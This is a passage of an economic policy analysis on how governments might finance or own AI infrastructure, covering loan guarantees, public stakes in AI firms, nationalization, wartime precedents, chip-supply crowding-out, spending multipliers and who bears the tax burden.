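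Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines, relied heavily on buying vaccines in advance. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if regulators authorized the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. Other companies received money up front. The government promised up to $2.1 billion to Sanofi and GSK and up to $1.2 billion to AstraZeneca, but American regulators never authorized either vaccine. They authorized Pfizer's that December, and the company sold almost $37 billion of it worldwide the following year.

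An advance purchase needs a clear test of success, which vaccines had and AGI lacks. It would work better for something measurable, such as computing power at a secure site. Even then, AI is getting cheaper so quickly that a government fixing a price today could badly overpay for next year's work.

Britain and France agreed in 1986 to have the Channel Tunnel built without public money or guarantees. Banks and shareholders put up about £6 billion. Construction cost about 80 percent more than planned, and when the tunnel opened in 1994 it had far fewer customers than its owner, Eurotunnel, had forecast. A rescue in 2007 cut the debt from £6.2 billion to £2.8 billion and left the original shareholders with a small minority of the company. The two governments had helped by extending Eurotunnel's right to run the tunnel to 99 years, but investors bore most of the loss, and the tunnel stayed open.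 After a similar failure, an AI data centre would still have its building and power supply, but its chips might be nearly worthless.

### A guarantee on $100 billion of debt

A guarantee creates a contingent liability, which is a cost the state pays only if something goes wrong. Suppose the government guarantees $100 billion of data-centre loans. Each loan has a 20 percent chance of default, and the government can recover 40 percent of a failed loan by selling the assets. The expected cost is:

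$100 billion × 0.20 × (1 − 0.40) = $12 billion

If every loan defaulted, the loss at the same recovery rate would be $60 billion. But the recovery rate could be lower, because everyone would be selling used chips at once. If the servers and networking, which make up about 65 percent of the cost, were worth nothing and the rest sold for half its cost, the government would recover $17.5 billion and lose $82.5 billion, plus any unpaid interest it had guaranteed.

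The chance that all the loans default depends on how closely they are linked. If ten unrelated borrowers have equal loans and each has a 20 percent chance of default, the chance that all ten default is 0.2 to the power 10, or about 1 in 10 million. If all ten rely on the same customer, it could be close to 20 percent. At a constant recovery rate, the expected cost is $12 billion in both cases, but with a shared customer the government would have about an 80 percent chance of paying nothing and a 20 percent chance of paying at least $60 billion.

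Under a 1990 law, the federal budget records the expected cost of a loan guarantee when the government makes it. Congress could therefore guarantee $100 billion of construction loans by setting aside about $12 billion. If defaults cost more than that, the Treasury would pay the difference without another vote. If the guarantee cut the interest rate by 3 percentage points, the borrowers would immediately start saving $3 billion a year, and they would keep all the profits.

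Such loans can be closely linked. By November 2025, OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it, according to Warren's letter, while OpenAI itself had comparatively little debt.

### The dispute over a backstop for OpenAI

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in an interview that the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would allow the financing of AI chips. After an outcry, she said she had explained herself badly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the next day that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He also said, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail" (Bajwa, 2025, *OpenAI does not 'want government guarantees' for massive AI data center buildout*). David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout.

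Altman acknowledged talks about loan guarantees for chip factories, though OpenAI had not formally applied for any, according to Reuters' *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers* (2025). In a letter to the White House that October, OpenAI had also proposed grants, cost sharing, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that these manufacturers would include suppliers of copper, aluminium and electrical steel, and that OpenAI hoped to cut the wait for transformers and other grid equipment from years to months.

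In the same letter, OpenAI asked Congress to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres. The request drew less anger than Friar's remark, but it could have cost more. On $100 billion of qualifying construction, the credit would cost $35 billion, nearly three times the expected cost of the guarantee in the example, and taxpayers would pay it even if every data centre succeeded. Altman's denial was accurate about guarantees, but OpenAI still wanted public help with its data centres.

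In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025), Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, suggested that OpenAI might be entangling itself with the government and the economy so that Washington would have no choice but to rescue it. She later calculated that OpenAI's commitments of $1.4 trillion over eight years exceeded its likely revenue by up to $300 billion. That estimate leaves out about $90 billion of expected revenue in 2026 and 2027. But it also assumes that OpenAI could spend all its revenue on those commitments, with nothing left for salaries or other expenses, so the true gap could easily be larger.

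Altman also proposed that governments build and own computing centres and keep the profits. He called this a "strategic national reserve of computing power", according to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*. This would be fairer to taxpayers than a guarantee, since they would own what they paid for, but they would also bear the loss when the chips became obsolete.

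The federal government does not appear to have given a guarantee for OpenAI's data centres, but it does lend to the industry's suppliers. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's electricity.

### Public shares in AI companies

If taxpayers share the losses, they could also demand part of the profits. The government did this with Intel in August 2025, when it took 9.9 percent of the chipmaker for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants it had already awarded but not yet paid, so the government got shares for money it had planned to give away. By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 percent, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), which would make the stake worth more than $40 billion.

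The stake has been very successful so far, but one lucky purchase is little evidence that the next will succeed. The government spent about $50 billion rescuing General Motors during the financial crisis and lost about $11 billion of it. Lichtenberg reported that the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, counted about 20 companies in which the Trump administration held stakes by June 2026.

Trump has also discussed a public stake in AI developers. In June he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", and officials talked to companies about donating shares. OpenAI proposed that it and the other leading American developers each give a 5 percent stake to a common fund. The proposal is modeled on Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*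 put the value of OpenAI's stake at about $42.6 billion, based on the company's March valuation.

Donated shares would cost the Treasury nothing, but they would pay each person little. A 5 percent stake in OpenAI comes to about $124 per American, and paying out 5 percent of that each year would give each person about $6. The fund would also be riskier than Alaska's, which spreads oil money across many industries, because it would hold shares in a few companies that could all lose value at the same time.

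Axios pointed out that the government would gain a financial interest in whether to restrict OpenAI's models, when the White House was already deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful ones. An owner with 5 percent has some reason to protect a company, though far less than an owner with half. Some investors dismissed the offer as a publicity stunt. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggested that the companies may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make money.

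The talks were still "conceptual" in early July, according to The Decoder, and a deal might need an act of Congress. The Intel deal used money from an existing law, and no similar law covers AI developers. The September safety accord did not address the companies' ownership.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants to make the transfer compulsory and ten times larger. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, paid in shares, on the stock of AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from AI. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the shares' voting rights to block decisions it thought would hurt the public. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*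 that paying out 5 percent of the fund's value each year would give every American more than $1,000.

The arithmetic is correct, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 a person. But the fund could not sell shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends, as Sanders told Roll Call (*Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). The other shareholders would receive the same dividends on their half, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, nearly as much as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to invest in 2026. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable. The payments would probably start much lower, or else reduce spending on new data centres.

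The tax would also discourage new companies. Newsday reported that any firm reaching the sales threshold later would have to pay it too. Investors who expected a start-up to be worth $10 billion would have to plan on keeping $5 billion. The companies would surely argue in court that taking half their stock is a seizure that requires compensation, whatever it is called in the bill.

Sacks, who had left the White House by then, joked that he could almost support the proposal as a "stupidity tax" on AI executives who had frightened the public. He seriously objected that public ownership would speed up the merging of companies and government. He warned that officials could use AI to watch Americans, rewrite history and reward approved behaviour (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Sanders replies that a dozen executives now make these decisions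 without any democratic check, and that the public needs the power to refuse.

Sacks's objection applies much more to voting rights than to dividends. A fund with non-voting shares could pay households without telling a developer how to train its models, but it would give up the power to refuse, which Sanders considers essential. His bill limits presidential control by making the president choose from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, though that limit is weaker when one party controls both the White House and Congress.

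Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that a government with so much at stake would have reason never to let the companies fail. Sanders's bill forbids the fund to bail them out, but a later Congress could vote for a bailout from general revenue. If share prices fell, a fund that owns half the shares would bear half the loss. Sanders says the companies would bear the losses rather than the government, but this is true only in the sense that the Treasury would have spent no cash.

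Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, which improves its chances of a hearing, but the bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Nationalization after a market failure

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, would have the government wait for the companies to fail before nationalizing them. In their August article, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they argue that the two developers may be useful to society without ever being good investments. The companies' models are expensive to train and lose much of their value within months, while competitors give away models that are only slightly worse.

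If investors gave up on the companies, Schneier and Sanders would split each in two. National laboratories answerable to Congress would develop the models. Local or regional utilities would run the data centres and charge regulated prices, as water and power companies do. The laboratories would publish more of their work, stop racing to build AGI, and save money by training fewer competing models. Investors and executives would get no special payout, and researchers would earn civil-service salaries.

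Waiting until a developer went bankrupt would make the purchase much cheaper than the $1–1.3 trillion estimated above for a healthy one. The shareholders might get nothing, and the company could cancel many of its contracts. But the losses would fall on the cloud companies and lenders that had built data centres for it, and they would probably ask for help too. The running costs would remain. Anthropic's computing alone costs almost $40 billion a year, a fifth of the $200 billion that Schneier and Sanders say Congress already spends on research and development.

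Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, doubts that the state could run such a business. His *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026) argues that a government AI would be obsolete before it was finished, and that politicians would choose sites to please their voters and supporters. He was writing about a model built from scratch and about Senator Sanders's plan. The obsolescence objection is weaker for a company that already has a leading model and a staff, if the staff stay. Schneier and Sanders reply that anyone unhappy with public pay can leave, if any private laboratory can still afford to pay more. Google and Meta probably could, because they have other profitable businesses. The government might then end up with the data centres but without many of the best researchers.

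Conrail is a more encouraging precedent. In 1976 the federal government combined several bankrupt railroads that the Northeast could not do without. It spent about $7 billion on the company, made it profitable and sold it in 1987 for less than $2 billion. Taxpayers lost most of their money, but freight service continued. An AI project would differ from Conrail because its computing hardware would need replacing every few years and its engineers could more easily leave for richer competitors.

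The proposal is still an article, not a bill, and the condition it depends on has not been met. OpenAI and Anthropic were both still releasing leading models in November.

### What the autumn fall in AI shares changes

On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

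A fall of this size makes private finance more expensive and makes guarantees more attractive to borrowers but riskier for taxpayers. If the chance of default in the example rose from 20 to 35 percent and the recovery rate fell from 40 to 25 percent, the expected cost would rise from $12 billion to about $26 billion. Investors were already worried about AI debt. Patterson and Mallaby's *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* cites a Bank of America survey in which almost 40 percent of fund managers named the big technology companies' AI spending as the most likely source of a panic in the debt market.

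Advance purchase holds up better, provided the government pays only on delivery. A company short of investors might accept a lower price in return for a firm order, although it could still fail before delivering anything. If private partners cut back on shared-cost projects, Congress would have to pay more or do less. A charge on AI use depends on sales, which can keep growing while share prices fall. A federal site with a grid connection would also keep its value, and the government could pass it to another developer if it had leased the land instead of giving it away.

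The effect of a fall in share prices on public shareholdings depends on what the government paid. If Intel fell by a quarter from its July price, in line with the chip index, the government's stake would still be worth more than $30 billion, over three times its cost. If Senator Sanders's $7 trillion fund lost a quarter of its value, it would hold $5.25 trillion and the annual payment would fall to about $770 a person, if the companies could pay it. Donated shares would lose value without costing taxpayers anything. Lichtenberg called a public stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars "a bailout in a blazer". That would be a good description if the government bought new shares to keep a struggling developer alive, but it is unfair to a gift of existing shares, which gives the companies no cash.

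A deeper fall would make the plan for nationalization more likely to be used and give Congress little time to set terms. In 2008, Congress had about two weeks to agree on a $700 billion bank rescue. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has already said Congress should not entertain a bailout of AI companies, according to Quartz, and Senator Ron Wyden would not approve one without "vigorous oversight" in place first.

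## What would the rest of the economy give up or gain?

Whether the money comes from taxes, bonds or guaranteed loans, the people who build the data centres can't build anything else at the same time. How much the rest of the economy gives up depends on what they would otherwise be doing.

Suppose a country has 1,000 electricians. In a year, each can wire ten homes, or 50 together can wire one data centre. The government orders four data centres, which takes 200 electricians.

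| | Slump: 800 electricians have work | Boom: all 1,000 have work |
|---|---|---|
| Homes wired before the order | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Homes wired after the order | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Homes lost per data centre | 0 | 500 |

In a slump, the government can hire idle electricians without reducing homebuilding. In a boom, it has to hire them away from homebuilders. If that takes a raise from $80,000 to $88,000, the government pays $17.6 million in wages, but its budget doesn't include the 2,000 homes that go unbuilt. Builders also have to match the new wage for the 800 electricians they keep, which adds $800 to the cost of each home. Because that $800 goes from home buyers to electricians, the country as a whole loses only the unbuilt homes. Training more electricians would reduce that loss, but only after a few years.

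### American consumers in the Second World War

The United States went through both situations within about three years. In 1940 about one worker in seven was unemployed, counting people in government relief jobs as unemployed. Military spending rose several-fold in 1941, yet consumers bought about 7 percent more than the year before. Carmakers sold nearly 3.8 million cars that year.

By 1942 the US economy was running out of spare capacity. The government stopped civilian car production that February, and the industry sold 139 cars in 1943. Officials rationed tyres, sugar, petrol, coffee, meat and shoes (three pairs a year). Housebuilding fell by about four-fifths between 1941 and 1944.

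The usual view is that the war nevertheless brought prosperity. Official figures show output growing by about half between 1941 and 1944 while consumption per person stayed roughly level. Unemployment fell to about 1 percent, and many families had steady wages for the first time in a decade. They also saved about a quarter of their after-tax income and spent much of those savings on cars and houses after the war.

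The economic historian Robert Higgs rejected this view in a 1992 article. Unemployment fell by about 7.5 million between 1940 and 1944, but the armed forces grew by nearly 11 million, so he attributed the fall to the draft rather than to a healthy economy. He also distrusted the price data, because price controls held down the official prices of goods that shoppers often couldn't find, or found only in worse quality or on the black market. Using a price index meant to correct for this, he found that consumption per person fell by about 6 percent between 1941 and 1943 and did not regain its 1941 level until after the war.

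Higgs is persuasive about the years after 1941, when even the official figures show almost no gain for consumers. His argument is weaker for 1940 and 1941, when rearmament put idle people to work and households could still buy what they wanted. An AI programme would begin with far fewer idle workers than in 1940. It would also take only 0.8 percent of GDP, compared with more than a third for the war, so most shoppers would notice it only in goods that use the same parts as data centres.

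### The Soviet defence burden

The Soviet Union gave its military first claim on resources for decades, and estimates of the cost vary widely. Its published defence budget in the late 1980s was about 2 percent of output, but in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev's government admitted to spending around 9 percent. The CIA estimated 15–17 percent for the 1980s, and some Soviet officials and émigré economists put the burden at 20–25 percent. The United States was spending about 6 percent.

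In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to defense, from 6–8 to 11–13 percent. Its analysts had not found more weapons, but had learned that Soviet factories used far more resources to make each one than the CIA had assumed. Soviet officials set prices by decree, so the accounts were a poor guide to what civilians gave up. Priority orders under the Defense Production Act would create a milder version of this problem, because the budget would not show the delays to other customers.

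The Soviet military had first pick of engineers, metals and electronics, and civilian factories got what remained. Soviet growth slowed from about 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 2 percent in the 1980s, but it's hard to say how much of that was due to defence. In a 1995 study, the economists William Easterly and Stanley Fischer mainly blamed diminishing returns to investment. An AI programme would be much smaller than even the lowest credible estimate of the Soviet defence burden. But with permanent priority, it could still take a large share of a scarce input, and chips and memory are both scarce now.

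### What AI already takes from other buyers

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced chips. Three firms dominate the memory chip market, and another three make most large gas turbines. Buyers can wait years for transformers and grid connections. Competition for power can raise household electricity bills.

Experienced researchers are scarce too. By the autumn of 1941, Vannevar Bush's wartime agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), had already involved 78 percent of top American physicists and 52 percent of top chemists, according to *America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat, 2020). Money can't quickly produce many more experienced researchers. The economist Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that much of an increase in federal research funding goes into higher pay for scientists and engineers, and that estimates that ignore this could overstate the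 funding's benefits by 30 to 50 percent. AI systems may ease the shortage by doing more of the research, but they need chips to do it.

Memory provides the best evidence of what other buyers lose, because phones and computers need it too. The market researcher IDC estimates that AI orders and supply agreements now account for about half of the available capacity for DRAM (working memory) and NAND (storage). IDC's December forecast appears in Gangwar (2026), *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. The table combines IDC's forecasts with 2025 figures, some calculated from the growth rates.

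| | 2025 | 2027 (forecast) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones shipped | 1.27 billion | 953 million | −25% |
| Smartphones under $200 | 533 million | 180 million | −66% |
| Average smartphone price | about $455 | $682 | +50% |
| PCs shipped | about 296 million | 227 million | −23% |

IDC says demand from AI data centres is the main cause and expects no relief until the second half of 2028. DRAM prices rose 47 percent and NAND prices 63 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026). Phone shipments fell by a record 22 percent in the third quarter, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026).

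Only part of the 50 percent rise in the average price comes from phones getting more expensive. As GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) explains, the average also rises when cheap models become a smaller part of the market, even if no price changes. If phones under $200 cost $130 on average in both years, the shift away from them would raise the overall average from $455 to about $585, a little more than half of the increase. The rest would come from a 17 percent rise in the average price of the other phones, in line with IDC's prediction that every major brand will raise prices by 10–30 percent. For someone who can only afford a $130 phone, though, the loss is worse than a 17 percent price rise, because there may be no new phone to buy.

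The forecasts are not very stable. In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) forecast a steeper fall for 2026 than the 14 percent IDC now predicts, but IDC has cut its forecast for 2027 by 72 million phones. Some people may be buying early to avoid the price rises. Many others will keep their old phones for longer, so a drop of 314 million phones a year doesn't mean that as many people will go without one.

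All this happened without a state AI programme or a rationing board. Technology companies offered more for memory than phone makers could. TechSpot notes that some data-centre operators have secured chips before they have the electricity to run them.

### What would state orders add?

A programme costing $266 billion in 2027 would come on top of the more than $1.5 trillion that TrendForce expects nine large American and Chinese technology companies to invest that year. That is about 18 percent more. If the programme used memory in the same proportion, and AI accounts for half of all memory, total demand would rise by about 9 percent. A standard approximation gives the effect on the price:

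price rise = extra demand ÷ (supply response + demand response)

The supply response is the percentage by which factories increase production when the price rises by 1 percent, and the demand response is the percentage by which other customers cut their purchases. Factories can hardly expand over a year or so. If the supply response is 0.1 and the demand response is 0.5, state purchases equal to 9 percent of output raise the price by 9 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 15 percent. Factories then produce 1.5 percent more, and other customers buy 7.5 percent less. Five-sixths of the state's memory is therefore memory that other customers would have bought.

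If manufacturers have several years to build factories, the supply response might be 1.5. The price would then rise by 4.5 percent, and three-quarters of the memory the state buys would come from new production. These response figures are illustrative, but supply does respond more when manufacturers have more time. A government order for delivery in 2027 would mostly take chips from other buyers, while a firm order for 2030 might persuade a manufacturer to build another plant.

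Mobilization can expand supply, as it did in the Second World War. After Japan seized the rubber plantations of Southeast Asia, the American government paid for a synthetic rubber industry, and production rose from less than 10,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944. Washington controlled the sites, materials and customers for those plants, but many of the factories that matter most for AI are in Taiwan and South Korea, where the Defense Production Act has no force.

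In the short run, phone buyers or private AI developers could lose out. Developers with long-term contracts would keep their supply of memory chips, so phone makers would lose more. If the government gave its own orders priority over those contracts, private AI work would have to wait, and the country would be better off only if the government used the chips better than private developers would have.

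A slump in private AI investment would change this by freeing chips, electricians and researchers, as in the first column of the electrician example. A state programme could then use them at little cost to anyone. The autumn fall in AI shares has not caused such a slump, since the largest technology companies still seem likely to invest more in 2027 than in 2026.

### Does a dollar of spending pay for itself?

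Economists measure how public spending affects output with a multiplier, the extra output from each extra dollar the government spends. If the multiplier is 1, total output rises by the amount spent on the programme, and the rest of the economy produces as much as before. If it is 0.3, output elsewhere falls by 70 cents for every dollar spent.

The IMF found that multipliers for defence spending are close to 1 on average, so a military build-up usually gives the country the weapons it paid for but no extra output. Prices can rise too, according to Global Issues' *Wars Impose Lasting Economic Costs, While More Defense Spending Means Hard Choices* (2026). The multiplier varies widely, depending on how a government pays for the spending (the deficits and taxes discussed earlier) and how much equipment it imports. *Macroeconomic impacts of EU defense spending* estimates that the multiplier after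 one year is about three times as large in a country that imports little as in one that imports a lot. An American AI programme would spend heavily on Taiwanese chips and Korean memory, so its multiplier would probably be below average at first.

Gains may also take time to reach other firms. *Breaking Down the US Employment Multiplier Using Micro-Level Data* (2025) matched American defence contracts with employment records. Firms without contracts lost workers at first, but by the third year they accounted for half of the regional job gains. The initial jobs at contractors cost about $290,000 each per year. At that price, $266 billion would pay for about 920,000 jobs for a year, but a programme that spent most of its money on hardware would support fewer.

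The space race seems to have done worse than the average military build-up. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) studies manufacturing between 1947 and 1992. NASA chose contractors that already had promising technology, so simply comparing places with and without NASA contracts would be misleading. Kantor and Whalley instead used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to work out which technologies a space programme needed, and used pre-1958 American patents to identify which industries in which counties already specialized in them. They then compared how those industries and others changed after the race began.

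Kantor and Whalley found that employment, output and capital in the favoured industries grew by 35–50 percent relative to the rest (*Technological spillovers*, American Economic Association, 2025). They found no gains for other industries in the same county or for neighbouring counties, and little evidence that anyone became more productive. They estimated a multiplier of about 0.3, compared with 0.6–0.8 for government spending in general, according to Florida State University's *FSU Researcher Provides New Insight Into Economic Outcomes*.

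The exact multiplier is uncertain. Kantor and Whalley's 2023 draft of *Moonshot* had one of 1.6, five times as large. On $266 billion of spending, the larger multiplier implies a gain of $160 billion for the rest of the economy, while the smaller one implies a loss of $186 billion. Neither version found evidence that the technology made neighbouring firms more productive, so that result is more reliable than either multiplier. The study covers only manufacturing and leaves out universities and NASA's own laboratories, so it would miss benefits such as better weather forecasts from satellites.

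Some economists are much more optimistic. *Directed Innovation Policies and the Supermultiplier* (Ciaffi, Deleidi and Mazzucato, 2026) analysed the whole American economy from 1947 to 2018 and found strong, lasting growth after increases in public research spending. National data can capture benefits that reach distant places, which comparisons between counties may miss, but they make it harder to separate the effect of research from everything else that changed in the same years.

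### Research that led to more research

The evidence on invention is more encouraging than that on output. Between 1940 and 1945, the Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 research contracts, worth over $9 billion in today's money. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

Gross and Sampat divided the country into clusters, each covering one type of technology in one county, and measured the share of each cluster's 1940s patents that OSRD funded. Heavily and lightly funded clusters had followed similar patenting trends before 1940. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40–50 percent more patents a year than those with no OSRD funding.

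In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT developed radar, communications patents rose almost 30-fold during World War II and then fell back to roughly their old level. They didn't rise sharply again until the 1950s, and by 1965 they were more than ten times the pre-war number. Neither the wartime contractors' patents nor continued government funding explains the later growth. Gross and Sampat instead credit the new firms and inventors who gathered where the wartime work had been done.

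Some of that growth may have been drawn from other places, since an inventor who moves to Massachusetts no longer files patents in Ohio. Gross and Sampat acknowledge this, so they also compared the United States with Britain and France. After the war, American patenting in the most heavily funded technologies was over 40 percent higher than the comparison would predict. This is good evidence that the OSRD steered American invention towards electronics and communications, but weaker evidence that it increased the total, because some of those inventors might otherwise have worked on engines or chemicals.

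Public research money can also draw in private money. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) used data on industries in rich countries and on French firms. It found that a 10 percent rise in government-funded research led to a 5–6 percent rise in privately funded research in the same industry or firm, and that productivity rose as well. Governments often fund industries that are already growing, which would make their funding look more effective than it is, so the paper used predicted changes in defence research, which depend less on how well an industry is doing. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2021) gives a later version of the result as 52 cents of private research for each dollar of defence research. Goolsbee's work suggests that part of those 52 cents may be higher pay for the same researchers, though that wouldn't explain the productivity gains.

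### Which of these would AI resemble?

The results differ partly because some measure patents and others measure research budgets or output. A county can double its patents without a noticeable change in its factories' output, and a valuable invention may earn most of its money elsewhere. The results also depend on the kind of work a programme funds. The OSRD paid for early work in many fields, including radar, computing and mass-produced penicillin. Companies found civilian uses for much of it after the war, though secrecy slowed some of that invention. Apollo had one goal and, in Kantor's words, "cobbled together ideas that were already existing". Whalley suggests judging such a programme by how much people value completing the mission.

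AI has at least as many civilian uses as wartime electronics, so a programme that published new methods could have similarly broad benefits. Whalley says the gains from AI may take years to appear, because firms first have to learn how to use it. But the OSRD worked in fields where companies had done little, and it started when the federal government paid for almost no research outside agriculture. Today companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, so public money would probably add most in the areas they neglect, such as the safety research and alternative technical approaches that Chessen and Martell want to fund.

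The giant computer that Berg and Ho costed looks more like Apollo. The project would mostly do what companies already do, on a larger scale. The estimate of 52 cents of extra private research is a poor guide to a programme of this size, because spending $266 billion would more than double the federal research budget, far more than the ordinary funding changes behind the estimate.

Moretti and colleagues found that government research in one country also raises private research in the same industry abroad. That is good for the world, but some of the benefit of a programme meant to win a race could go to the rival. The gains can also be very uneven at home. Ten institutions received 60 percent of the OSRD's money, and Gross and Sampat found that the places it favoured kept pulling ahead of the rest for at least 25 years after the war.

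## Which groups would bear the cost?

The costs of an AI programme would also be uneven, and many of the people who bear them would not pay the government directly. Suppose the government imposes an extra $100 million tax on a chip company. The company makes the payment, but the cost ultimately falls on people, and the way it is divided among them is called the tax's incidence. If the company responds by holding wages down by $25 million and raising prices by $15 million, workers bear $25 million of the tax, customers bear $15 million, and shareholders bear the remaining $60 million.

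The burden falls most heavily on people with the fewest alternatives. Workers with few other job options accept lower pay, and customers with no other supplier accept higher prices. The Congressional Budget Office assumes that workers bear about a quarter of the corporate income tax and owners of capital bear the rest. The same reasoning applies to costs that are not formally taxes, such as higher electricity bills.

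### Taxpayers by income

Before the Second World War, the federal income tax was a tax on the well-off. In 1939 a married couple paid nothing on their first $2,500, when the average full-time wage was about $1,300. By 1944 Congress had cut the couple's exemption to $1,000 and raised the lowest rate from 4 to 23 percent. A couple living on one wage of $2,500, by then only a little above average, owed about $300, or 12 percent of their income. Changes like these, along with rising wages, increased the number of taxpayers about tenfold.

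The US individual income tax raised about $0.9 billion in fiscal 1940 and $18.4 billion in fiscal 1945. Most of the new revenue probably came from people on ordinary and middle incomes, because few people earned enough to pay the top rate. That rate was 79 percent on income above $5 million in 1939, and 94 percent on income above $200,000 (nearly $4 million in today's money) in 1944.

An AI programme on NASA's scale would cost far less, about $266 billion in 2027. To cover that with a surtax like the one in 1968, Congress would need to add roughly 10 percent to everyone's income tax bill. In 2022 the top 1 percent of taxpayers by income paid about 40 percent of the tax, and the lower half paid about 3 percent. At those shares, the average extra bill would be about $70,000 for the top 1 percent and $100 for the lower half.

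A payroll tax would spread the cost differently. Social Security tax applies only to wages up to a limit, which was $184,500 in 2026. Raising $266 billion that way would take about 2.3 percent of wages up to the limit. Someone earning $50,000 would lose $1,150 a year, while someone earning $1 million would lose about $4,200, or 0.4 percent. Employers would pay half of the tax, but most economists think workers bear that half too, through lower pay.

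### Taxing war profits

Congress also taxed companies that profited from the war. Under the excess-profits tax, a company could treat as normal either 95 percent of its average profit from 1936 to 1939 or a set return on its capital. In 1944 the government took 95 percent of any profit above that, though it promised to return a tenth of the tax after the war. A company that had averaged $10 million before the war and made $30 million in 1944 had an excess of $20.5 million and owed $19.5 million on it.

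In theory, shareholders bear nearly all of such a tax, because a company's most profitable price is the same with or without it. But a company that keeps only 5 cents of each extra dollar of profit has little reason to avoid waste. The tax bill also depends heavily on which years count as normal. Nvidia earned about $4 billion in fiscal 2023, just before the AI boom reached its accounts, and $73 billion in fiscal 2025. If 2023 were the normal year, the wartime formula would have raised about $65 billion from Nvidia's 2025 profit, a quarter of what the AI programme needs. A developer that was still losing money would have paid nothing, however much its shares had risen.

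In 1942 the armed forces were ordering goods that nobody had made before, so neither they nor their suppliers knew what the goods should cost. A contract renegotiation law passed that April let officials review a company's profits on war work afterwards and demand back whatever they judged excessive. They recovered around $11 billion, although companies would have owed much of that in excess-profits tax anyway. Renegotiation would suit AI contracts fairly well, since nobody knows what a data centre secure against foreign spies should cost. It would not help phone makers who paid more for memory because of government orders.

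### Does conscription make the rich pay?

The political scientists Scheve and Stasavage (2010) argue in *The Conscription of Wealth* that mass warfare led voters to demand such high tax rates on the rich. The need for money doesn't explain that demand. Scheve and Stasavage studied two centuries of tax data from 20 countries, according to Michigan Radio.

Scheve and Stasavage's argument depends on what people consider fair. New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation* describes two familiar positions, that everyone deserves equal treatment and that a dollar is a smaller sacrifice for someone earning $10 million than for someone earning $10,000. Scheve and Stasavage think a third position matters more, that the rich should pay extra when the state has already treated them better. A military draft makes this position persuasive because ordinary families give up their sons, while the owners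 of arms factories are often too old to fight and may profit from the war. On this view, a state that conscripts labour should conscript wealth too.

The timing of taxes on the rich fits this explanation. They rose with the world wars and came under pressure as memories of the wars faded, while the spread of democracy seems to have had little effect, according to *Taxing the Rich*, EuropeNow's review of the two scholars' later book. But the wars also required enormous sums, and a government that needs a third of GDP will tax anyone who has money. Tchaouchev (2025) points out in *The Costs of War* that comparing tax rates between countries can't isolate the mechanism.

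The Vietnam War is a rough test of the compensation theory because it was comparatively cheap but still had a draft. The United States conscripted nearly 2 million men, and student deferments spared many from better-off families. According to the theory, this should have produced a strong demand to tax the rich. But Congress had cut the top tax rate from 91 to 70 percent just before the main build-up, and the 1968 surtax did not single out the rich. A defender of the theory could reasonably answer that the armed forces took less than 2 percent of the population, compared with more than 8 percent in 1944, but that would mean the theory applies only when a draft is very large.

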